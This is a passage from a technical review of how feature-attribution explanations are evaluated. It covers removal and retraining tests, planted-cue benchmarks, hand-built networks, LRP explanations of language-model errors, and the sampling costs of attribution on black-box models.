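A search for the highest score should find a high one, but it might do so by choosing words whose deletion confuses the model instead of words the model relied on. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this problem and found no strong evidence. The search also did well on average on other metrics and was competitive in tests with a known correct answer. I give more weight to the tests with a known answer, because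 the other metrics in the study also delete words and could reward the same artefacts.

Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call a duality between definition and evaluation. Every metric defines an explanation method, the one that maximises it, and every method defines a metric on which it comes first, such as closeness to its own output. A high score alone therefore can't show which method is right, and they suggest measuring whether explanations help people with actual tasks.

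Hase and colleagues had compared search with standard methods a year earlier, using BERT models and limiting each method to a fixed number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Their simplest search drew random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. Their *parallel local search* started from ten random sets, made small changes to each, and kept the changes that improved the score. It was the only method that consistently beat random search. In the main results, across five datasets and two ways of training the models, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, while LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven of ten. Random search beat integrated gradients in all 20 comparisons across the two metrics.

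Integrated gradients still did far better than a truly random ranking in Zhou and Shah's experiment, at 0.481 to 0.006. Random search has the advantage of evaluating the metric hundreds of times before it settles on an answer, which integrated gradients never do. Hase and colleagues found that this access to the test often helps more than a theory of importance.

Hase and colleagues also found that good scores were easier to get on models with ordinary training than on models trained with masked inputs. On a dataset of yes/no questions, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 56 points on the ordinary models and 32 on those trained with masked inputs. They explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal moves its confidence to 0 or 1. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore partly reflect a model's fragility on unfamiliar inputs.

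Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area. In each training step, they keep a random number of top-ranked pixels, run the original model on them, and adjust the second network to bring the model's output closer to its output for the full image. Once trained, the second network explains an image without a new search. But one ranking can't always be best at every size. For f = ab + 0.8c with all features at 1, the best single feature to keep is c, while the best pair is a and b. A ranking can give the best set at every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one, which Møller and colleagues state as an assumption.

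### Retraining the model

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on data with those features removed, a large drop suggests that they carried information about the label.

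However, the new model may solve the task differently. Suppose the original model is f = x₁ and the data contain an exact copy of x₁ in another column, x₂. A correct explanation ranks x₁ first. After ROAR removes x₁, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the result would suggest that x₁ was unimportant. ROAR measures what information the data contain, which can differ from what the original model used. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only score a large set of explanations together, so it can't check the explanation of one decision. They make a similar objection to tests that leave the original model unchanged but score its explanations with a separately trained model.

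### Changing the intervention

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the model as it is and vary the test. They keep the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = ( score with the kept tokens − score of an empty input ) / ( original score − score of an empty input )

They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50 percent is chance. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" at 0.78 and an empty input at 0.50, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92 percent. Replacing them with tokens from different reviews gives 0.61, 0.39 and 68 percent.

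Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations based on attention weights across seven language models and four English tasks. Switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across their 55 percent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was a drop from 86 to 43 percent, for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But on long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71 to 92 percent with replacement.

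Comparing explanations with random sets also revealed failures that a raw score would hide. In 18 of 56 cases with deletion, the explanation did worse than random sets on average. This count covers both attention and gradient explanations. In half of the 18 cases, the win rate was between 45 and 50 percent, close to chance, but the lowest was below 30 percent. Most of the failures involved gradients, which often selected words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

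Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between interventions as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, but two interventions can agree and still share a flaw. The replacement tokens in their study may carry hints about the label, despite a filter meant to prevent this. The main experiments also test only what the model can do with the kept tokens alone, so they measure a form of sufficiency.

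### Controlling how much a test keeps

Another flaw affects "soft" tests, which keep or remove each word with a probability equal to its attribution instead of cutting the ranking off at some k. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that these tests reward high attributions regardless of their quality. For example, suppose an explanation gives every word 0.99. The sufficiency test keeps almost the whole text, so the output barely changes. The comprehensiveness test removes almost everything, so the output changes a lot. The explanation would score almost perfectly on both tests, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two words.

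Their correction raises all the attributions to a power α, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and sᵢ the attribution of word i. Suppose one method gives two words 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.36. The original test keeps 1.5 words on average for the first method and 1.17 for the second. But the second list is just the first one squared, so after the correction both methods get the same result at every π.

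Huang and Chan compared methods on Llama and Mistral models over the full range of π. Their own gradient-based method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The correction equalizes the amount of text removed, but the test still removes words by setting their embeddings to zero, which produces inputs unlike those the models were trained on.

### Generated replacements

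*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) tests an explanation by erasing the 10 to 50 percent of an image that the explanation ranks highest. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then repaints the erased part as the classifier's second choice. If the classifier ranks "cat" first and "dog" second, the generator paints a dog. The explanation scores only if the prediction changes to "dog", not to another label such as "jigsaw puzzle".

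In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, tests that delete, blur or average pixels often failed to separate real explanations from random maps, while the new test did. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first in all the older tests, but Grad-CAM or a related method called FullGrad came first in the new one. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because its scattered maps produce strange-looking images.

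The new test has biases of its own. The generator can't repaint isolated pixels well, so Cohen and colleagues first average the maps over patches, which may penalize scattered maps. They also weight each success by comparing the explanation method's maps before and after repainting, so the method being tested helps determine its own score. The results match human preferences better than those of older tests, but this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

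### How large are the artefacts?

The evidence that removal tests are badly distorted is mixed. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated how much of the accuracy lost in such a test could come from artefacts. They blurred a growing share of the pixels in ImageNet photos, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area above ResNet-50's accuracy curve.

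To estimate the artefacts, they also blurred the lowest-ranked pixels. This should remove little that the network needs, so they counted the entire loss as artefact. But the highest-ranked pixels might form patterns that cause more damage when blurred. To check, they applied masks from other photos, shifted by random distances so that the masks carried no information about the photo being blurred. If masks of the highest-ranked pixels still did more damage than masks of the lowest-ranked ones, they added the difference to the estimate.

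| Ranking | Loss, up to 20% blurred | Artefacts, at most | Loss, up to 40% blurred | Artefacts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| Plain gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

With up to 20 percent of the pixels blurred, artefacts could explain at most about 3 percent of the loss for SmoothGrad, and subtracting them would not change the ranking of the methods. At 40 percent, Brocki and Chung could no longer separate SmoothGrad from its squared variant, but the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

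These figures are evidence against the suspicion that artefacts explain SmoothGrad's lead, at least for moderate blurring. They depend on a mask causing about the same artefacts on any photo. If the damage comes from how a mask interacts with the objects in a particular photo, borrowed masks would miss it. The study also covers only gradient methods, one network and blurring, which is a milder change than painting pixels black. It does show that a removal test can be accurate enough to rank methods by the effect of losing fine detail, but it doesn't establish whether that is the right effect to measure.

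### What does the explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between the tests does not come from measurement error. They rewrite eight existing tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. All eight check an explanation against the model's behaviour, but they check different claims. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. The list doesn't specify which claim is meant. Each test therefore completes the general definition of faithfulness in a different way, and the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

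Their case study is the US credit-refusal notice. Official guidance requires the reasons given in the notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons. They group related features into factors, compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and list the factors that contribute most to the difference in predicted risk.

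Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to settle one choice, the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

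The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
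| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Leave-one-out, which ranks factors by the effect of changing each one alone, would fix this case, but it would miss both of those factors if either alone were enough to trigger the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's requirements and purposes don't determine which ranking to use, so a lender that relies on Shapley values still has to justify the choice.

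## Which methods do best in direct comparisons?

Removal tests can only check an explanation against more altered inputs. A more direct comparison requires a model whose correct explanation is already known. Researchers can set the model's weights by hand, or train it on data that it can classify only by using a known cue.

### A network built by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of a convolutional network so that it identifies the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The network detects the four colours, counts the pixels of each and uses the counts as logits. Pixels of the winning colour therefore support the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect. All pixels of one colour matter equally, so the correct attributions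 are +1, −1 and 0 respectively.

Zhang and colleagues score an explanation by first scaling it so that its largest value is 1. Precision is the share of the total importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the importance of the relevant pixels divided by their number. Suppose two of four pixels are relevant, and a method gives them 1 and 0.5 and gives the irrelevant pixels 0.5 and 0. Precision and recall are then both 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A method passes if F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5.

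They also built a second network, which counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. The rankings by F1 were:

| Method | Colour network, winning colour only | Colour network, all patch colours, no reaction to unseen colours | Remainder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1 | not ranked |
| IBA | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
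| Extremal perturbation | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| LRP | not ranked | not ranked | 1 |

IBA limits how much information passes through a hidden layer, extremal perturbation searches for a small region that preserves the output, and DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with a modified backward pass. IBA and extremal perturbation identify only evidence for the answer, so they do worse in the middle column, where pixels that count against the answer also matter.

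LIME came first in both rankings of the colour network, but its result depended on how the software divided the picture into superpixels. It failed the test with one standard algorithm, and with another, its default, it passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. It passed at both levels with Segment Anything, a large neural network for outlining objects. The patches have clear outlines and a single colour apart from the background showing through, so they suit LIME unusually well.

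Occlusion and integrated gradients passed only with the right baseline. The usual default, black, looks almost the same as the background colour, which is (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255. But Zhang and colleagues had made the network react unpredictably to colours outside its list, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, and black wasn't on the list. Replacing a background pixel with black therefore changed the output, and both methods wrongly credited the background.

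For integrated gradients, using the background colour as the baseline guarantees part of the improvement. Each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − rᵢ, so every background pixel correctly gets zero. The same factor wrongly gives zero to the black pixels of a cat when the baseline is black. The result is hard to apply to ordinary photos, because they have no colour that the network is known to ignore. The paper is also inconsistent about which baselines it used for its first ranking. The main text gives black as the default for both methods, while an appendix lists the true background colour.

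On the remainder network, black is the true background, and LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were close to perfect on nearly all pictures. For a picture with 100 white pixels, the output is 10, and exact integrated gradients give each white pixel an attribution of 0.1 and each black pixel 0. But a picture with 90 white pixels has a remainder of 0, the same as an all-black picture, so completeness and symmetry force every attribution to be 0 even though the network counted all 90 white pixels.

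DeepSHAP had a different problem on the colour network, where it found the relevant pixels but did not reliably show which answer they supported. It passed when the signs of its attributions were ignored but failed when positive and negative pixels were assessed separately.

### Checking the insertion test

Zhang and colleagues also used the colour network to check removal tests. They report that the ranking of methods by insertion area correlated at 0.42 with the correct ranking when the network ignored unseen colours, but at only 0.02 when it reacted to them. For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Some drop is plausible because both tests replace pixels with black, which this network treats as unfamiliar.

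The size of the fall from 0.42 to 0.02 is doubtful because the first figure refers to all relevant pixels and the second only to pixels of the winning colour. The text of one appendix also contradicts its heading on whether the network had stopped reacting to unseen colours. Applying the usual formula to the rankings in the same tables gives different figures, 0.76 and −0.36. The recalculated figures also show much worse agreement when the network reacts to unseen colours, but they too are based on different sets of pixels.

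### What the hand-built network leaves open

A test on a hand-built network can reveal that a method fails, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, passing it doesn't show that the method will work on other models. They tested no transformers, and the methods rank differently even between their two networks.

Training would also probably not produce colour detectors like these. A detector for the value 127 outputs 1 at exactly 127 and 0 at 126 or 128, changing linearly in between. As the input moves from the background value of 20 to 127, the output stays at 0 for the first 106 of the 107 units. The gradient is therefore nonzero only in the last 1 percent of the path, and a 50-step numerical approximation of integrated gradients could easily miss most of it. Trained networks probably respond to colour more gradually, which would make integrated gradients easier to compute than they were here.

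### Why a network may ignore a planted cue

Most comparisons with a known answer use trained networks and a planted cue, such as a watermark on all the pictures of one class. An explanation counts as correct if it highlights the cue. But a network can reach perfect accuracy without using everything its designers planted.

Zhang and colleagues give a minimal example with one picture per class. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other has a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network learned to tell the pictures apart perfectly. It was still always right when shown only the objects near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central objects. An explanation that ignored the central objects would have been correct, but a benchmark that counted both the central and edge objects as important would have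 given it a lower score.

The problem also occurs in published benchmarks. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the class, and treated the background as the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on these data and found that it could recognise the class from either the background or the animal alone. An explanation that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right.

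### Making the cue necessary

Zhou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making the original labels unreliable. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. Without the cue, no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original picture contains no information about the label, so any model that does much better than chance must be using the cue. Random guessing would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting 95 percent of 200 test pictures right.

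Researchers altered photos of easily confused bird species with one of five cues, which were blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks at r = 0.5 and kept the 70 that exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these networks, almost all the importance should fall in the region of the cue. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close to that. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 percent of the importance in a region that covered 40 percent of the picture. A pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much importance as one outside it.

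Expecting 100 percent is somewhat too strict. High accuracy proves that the cue decides the predicted class, but the rest of the picture can still move the score a little. Suppose a watermark covers 1,000 of 50,000 pixels and each of its pixels has an importance of 0.01, for a total of 10. If every other pixel has a random value of ±0.0001, these values nearly cancel out, but their absolute values add up to 4.9. The watermark's share is then only 67 percent, even though it dominates the score and a ranking would put all of its pixels first.

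This objection doesn't explain the other failures. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. If only one class has watermarks, a corner without one is evidence for the other class. LIME works by hiding parts of an image, so it can't add a missing watermark. The importance scores for the cue should also have grown during training, as the networks came to rely on it more, but they did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. No method reliably found the less visible cues, which developers would most need help finding.

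Zhou and colleagues then varied r to see how the methods divide credit between a cue and the original picture. At r = 0.7, the bird alone allows at most 70 percent accuracy, while the cue alone allows 100 percent. Starting from 50 percent for guessing, the Shapley value of the cue is at least

½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.7) = 0.4

out of a total of 0.5, which is 80 percent of the credit. As r rose, SHAP gave less of the credit to watermarks, as expected, but it showed no such trend for the other cues. These expected values divide up the accuracy over a whole dataset, however, while SHAP divides up the score for one picture. A mismatch is therefore not proof that SHAP miscalculated.

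The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached 97 percent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words, which is a reason not to read attention weights as an explanation.

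### Do explanations follow brightness?

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain a classifier of horse photos, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class, this became a well-known example of an explanation exposing a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

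They trained networks on 9,600 photos of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the shortcut condition, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each class had the watermark, and in the clean condition, no photos had it. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photo a higher "dog" score than a random cat photo.

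| Training photos | Shortcut test photos | Balanced test photos | Clean test photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. The watermark made almost no difference to the balanced networks' performance.

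Clark and colleagues then applied integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method), two variants of LRP and deconvolution (an older backward-pass method) to the networks. On photos with a watermark, the watermarked region received about twice the average importance in all three training conditions. On the same photos without the watermark, that region received about average importance. Across all three conditions, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance. The difference between the shortcut and balanced conditions explained at most 3 percent.

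The watermark may deserve some of this importance. Networks trained on clean photos gave it the most importance, but the table shows that it also interfered with their predictions. A balanced network may need the watermark too. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus the watermark's brightness, and another contains only the brightness. A good model subtracts the second pixel from the first, so it relies on a pixel that carries no information about the class by itself. A faithful explanation would highlight that pixel. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that models use features in this way, but they judge explanations by whether the highlighted features are informative about the label. Their comparison therefore shows that the five methods can hardly distinguish a shortcut from a harmless correction, but not that the maps ignore the model.

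A further experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. But Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP now gave the region *less* importance when it contained a watermark than when it didn't. Integrated gradients did the same for the shortcut and balanced networks.

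Multiplying by the input can produce this reversal. If the score is 0.5x and a bright pixel has x = 0.9, gradient times input is 0.45. In the reversed code the pixel is u = 0.1 and the same score is 0.5 − 0.5u, so gradient times input is −0.05. The attribution is nine times smaller in size, although the picture and the score haven't changed. The plain gradient has a size of 0.5 in both codes. Occlusion with a black square is also unaffected, as long as the software paints the square black rather than inserting zeros, which mean white in the reversed code.

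Clark and colleagues tested neither of these methods, and they used only one network design. Their results give reason to distrust several popular backward-pass methods on images with bright or high-contrast details, but they don't show whether perturbation methods do better.

### Recent language and vision models

Most comparisons on newer models have no known correct answer to check explanations against, and they return to removal tests. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains errors made by Qwen3, a family of open language models. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of models that answer questions about pictures. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) scores human concepts such as "smiling" instead of pixels or patches.

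| Study | Model | Test | Result | Removal-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3, up to 4 billion parameters | Tokens masked before the error disappears, 60 failures (lower is better) | AttnLRP 1.7, CP-LRP 2.0, plain gradient 3.7 | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Insertion area, yes/no questions | Greedy search 0.93, IGOS++ 0.78, LLaVA-CAM 0.77 | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Insertion area, yes/no questions | Greedy search 0.92, IGOS++ 0.79, LLaVA-CAM 0.76 | Yes |
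| Tokas and colleagues | ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer | Rank correlation with the effect of masking the concept | Hide and Seek highest, TCAV 0.03 to 0.32 | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues | Convolutional network | Variation in importance explained by whether the watermark was informative | At most 3 percent for all five methods | No |

### Relevance propagation against plain gradients

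Tan and colleagues ask why a model chose a wrong token over a better one, so they explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the model wrote a comma after "golden halls". They subtract the logit of "and" from the logit of the comma and divide the difference among the words of the request.

The test of a ranking was to mask its top tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the error. AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the two variants of relevance propagation for transformers, succeeded in all 60 cases and needed about two masked tokens on average. The plain gradient succeeded in 58 cases and needed 3.7.

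The plain gradient was at a disadvantage in this test. Tan and colleagues describe it as a gradient norm, which is never negative, so it can't separate tokens that favour the error from tokens that oppose it, and masking an opposing token makes the error more likely. Gradient times input keeps the sign and would have been a fairer comparison, especially since both LRP variants are modified versions of it. The test also counts any change of prediction as a success, even if masking only replaces one mistake with another.

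The cases are also a selective sample. Tan and colleagues kept only failures that met a few conditions, one of which was that replacing a single token put the model back on the right track. Between 17 and 41 percent of the failures qualified, depending on the benchmark.

For the travel plan, the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP is more faithful. LRP's highlights match what a reader would expect, but the model broke the rule against commas, perhaps because the rule had too little influence, so the masking results are better evidence than this example.

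### Search against gradients

Gu and colleagues consider perturbation methods "closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients" because these methods measure how the model behaves when evidence is kept or removed. But they rate methods such as LIME, RISE and SHAP as only moderately faithful and prefer to search for the best regions directly.

Their greedy search divides the picture into about 64 regions and starts with all of them hidden. It then reveals one region at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the answer's score the most. This takes about 4,000 model runs per picture. Their faster method, TRACE, looks for the best set of regions of a fixed size. In each of five rounds, it tries 32 random sets and keeps the best seven, whose regions become more likely to be picked in the next round. Starting the greedy search from TRACE's result raised the insertion area slightly on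 Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 0.931 to 0.935.

Greedy search had a far larger area under the insertion curve than LLaVA-CAM, which estimates importance from the model's internal activations and gradients, or IGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask. But greedy search picks each region to raise that same curve, so its lead is nearly inevitable. Hase and colleagues found the same advantage even for random search.

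The deletion results show that the alternatives also did badly in absolute terms. If both tests use the same replacement value, deleting regions from the top of a ranking produces the same pictures as inserting them from the bottom, so a ranking's deletion area equals the insertion area of the reversed ranking. LLaVA-CAM on Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a deletion area of 0.774 and an insertion area of 0.765, so its ranking would have scored slightly better on insertion if reversed. IGOS++ scored only 0.02 higher than its reversal. These results don't depend on the comparison with search, but both areas still come from unfamiliar, mostly blank pictures.

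Gu and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers by showing the model only a few regions of the image. TRACE found a set of regions that produced the right answer in 94 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96 percent for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++ found one in 73 and 70 percent, even though its ranking could supply a set of any size. These rates are useful to someone who wants a correct answer, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness, because TRACE searches for regions that raise the score of the target answer and the test then checks whether the model gives that answer. For example, if a model wrongly reports a dog, hiding most of the image may make it answer "no", whatever caused the mistake.

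### Masking concepts

Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, finds the part of a picture that shows a concept, hides it and records the drop in the predicted probability. TCAV, its main rival, needs access to the network because it finds a direction in a hidden layer that represents the concept and takes the derivative of the class score in that direction.

Tokas and colleagues obtained a "ground truth" by blacking out the concept, using labelled outlines, and recording the drop in probability. Hide and Seek agreed with this standard best on a dataset of faces and on one of everyday scenes. But the standard is also a perturbation method, and it differs from Hide and Seek mainly in how it locates the concept and what it covers the concept with. The high agreement shows that Hide and Seek finds roughly the right regions without labels. TCAV's low correlations show that a derivative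 in a hidden layer poorly predicts the effect of a black patch, but they do not show whether TCAV describes the network correctly. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between Hide and Seek and their standard might inflate their results, and they ran a further experiment to address this.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values beside gradients

Tan and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out or SHAP, the obvious perturbation methods to try, on their 60 failures. Two studies of smaller language models do compare both families directly. On RoBERTa, Zhou and Shah found that LIME and Shapley values clearly did best, integrated gradients and leave-one-out did almost equally well, and the plain gradient did far worse. On BERT, You and colleagues found that both LRP variants beat leave-one-out, narrowly on short reviews and by a wide margin on long ones, and that integrated gradients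 did far worse.

Both studies score the methods by deleting words. This should favour perturbation methods such as leave-one-out, but LRP, a backward-pass method, still beat it. The contrast between LRP and integrated gradients, another backward-pass method, suggests that the particular method matters more than its family. Neither study compared LIME with LRP, the leaders on the two models. BERT and RoBERTa read a whole text at once, and these studies used them only to classify it, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text.

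A comparison on generative models would need a way to remove a token without leaving an odd gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a version of leave-one-out for this purpose:

importance of token i = ln( P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt without token i) )

The denominator is the response's average probability over all the tokens that could stand in position i, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. These weights come from the model's next-token probabilities through Bayes' rule. This is conditional removal, with the language model supplying the replacements. Suppose only two words fit position i, both equally well, and the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.2 with the other. The denominator is 0.4, and the importance is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A negative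 value means the response would have been more likely with a typical replacement.

In one test, a small Llama model gave a rambling answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage". The second half of the label, "age", had negative importance. When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent, so the label did affect the response.

The method avoids mask tokens and blank embeddings, but an exact calculation has to try every token in the vocabulary at every position. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt would require about 1.5 million altered prompts, while a single backward pass gives the gradient for all 30 tokens. A large comparison of the two methods would therefore have to skip improbable replacements.

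## What can be learned without access to gradients?

Many of the strongest AI models are commercial services that outsiders can query but not inspect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that such services don't provide access to gradients or attention weights, which leaves perturbation as the way to study these models. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes this lack of access as the common setting for audits of AI agents, and mostly tests its method on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. What an outsider can learn then depends on what the service returns with each answer.

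### Three levels of access

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. A user with full access to these probabilities can alter the prompt and measure how the probability of a given answer changes. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not when it runs behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

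Some services return probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens. This is enough to explain a one-word answer, as long as the word stays on the list. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and falls off the list when the user removes a sentence. If the least likely token still listed has a probability of 0.02, the probability of "yes" has dropped by between 0.58 and 0.60. The drop in its natural logarithm is at least 3.4 but has no upper limit.

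A user who can see only the model's text has to pick a property of the answer, such as whether it recommends surgery, and sample many answers to the same prompt. The score is the share of answers with that property. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to zero takes fewer calls but hides information, because the score is then either 0 or 1 and stays the same until a change to the prompt is large enough to flip the answer.

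### The cost of 50 features

If the service returns an exact score, these are the costs for an input with 50 features:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 4,902 |
| Shapley values, exact | about 10¹⁵ |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward |

Each random order for the Shapley values needs 49 forward passes of its own, and all orders share the passes on the full input and the baseline. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass, so the plain gradient takes about as much as three forward passes and integrated gradients about as much as 150. Leave-one-out therefore takes less computing than integrated gradients here, though it wouldn't with several hundred features.

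With text alone, every score is an estimate. If a property has a true probability p, its share among n sampled answers has a standard error of √( p(1 − p) / n ). For a probability near one half, the standard error of the difference between two such shares is

√( 0.25/n + 0.25/n ) = √( 0.5/n )

A drop of 0.05 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires n = 0.5 / 0.025² = 800. Leave-one-out needs 800 answers for each of 51 inputs, or 40,800 calls. Even then, a true drop of 0.05 passes the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 1,570 answers per input, or about 80,000 calls.

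A user can make fewer calls by collecting more answers for the original input than for each altered one, since all 50 comparisons use the original. With 3,200 answers for the original and 460 for each altered input, the standard error is still 0.025, but the total falls to 26,200 calls. Probabilities far from one half also take fewer answers to estimate. For example, measuring a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 takes about 220 answers per input.

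Shapley values require many more model calls than leave-one-out when scores are exact, but not when they come from sampled text. The user can draw 800 random orders and sample one answer at each of the 51 steps, which again takes 40,800 calls. If the probabilities stay near one half, the standard error for each feature is again about 0.025, because averaging over the orders also averages out the randomness of the answers.

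### Ranking noise

Suppose perturbing one of the 50 features lowers the probability of a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.4, and perturbing any of the other 49 has no effect. A user who samples 50 answers per input makes 2,550 calls, and each estimated probability has a standard error of 0.07. By chance alone, the largest estimated drop among the 49 irrelevant features is typically about 0.16, so the feature that matters ranks first only about a quarter of the time. With 800 answers per input, it ranks first more than 99 percent of the time.

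Sorting any list of scores produces a top feature, so a noisy ranking looks as orderly as a reliable one. The top score is also likely to be an overestimate, because a feature is more likely to come first when chance has raised its score.

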